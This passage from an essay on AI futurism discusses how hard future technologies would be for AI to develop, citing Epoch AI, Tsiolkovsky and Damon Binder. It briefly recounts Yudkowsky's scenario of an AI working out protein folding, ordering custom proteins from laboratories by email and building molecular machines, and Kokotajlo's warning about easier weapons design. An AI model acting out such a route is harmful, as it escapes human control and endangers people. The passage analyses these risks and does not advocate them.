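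Yudkowsky describes a route of that kind, in which an AI works out how proteins fold, orders custom ones from laboratories by email and uses them to build molecular machines. This scenario doesn't require headroom in wings or sorting routines. His case for expecting it is based on how minds improve. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that better minds don't require exponentially more search. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and even the full version would not establish how hard the molecular machines are to design and build.

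Automated design could also be dangerous even if it never improved on existing designs. Kokotajlo warns that Skunkworks could make it much easier for small countries and groups to build weapons of mass destruction. Because design would take less effort, people who could never have hired experts could get designs as good as the experts'.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI may become but rarely about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It proposes estimating how long a given number of AI workers with given equipment would take to develop a particular technology. The nearest thing to a precedent is exploratory engineering, in which people use known physics to work out a plausible route to a future technology. In 1903, 41 years before the first rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used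 an equation for rocket motion to show that liquid fuels could make space travel possible and gunpowder could not.

Epoch AI knows of only one public study that adds explicit assumptions about AI. In it, Damon Binder designs a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour, and finds that the system could double in size within weeks. Epoch AI chose its historical examples because they succeeded, and concedes that a list including the failures might be far less encouraging.
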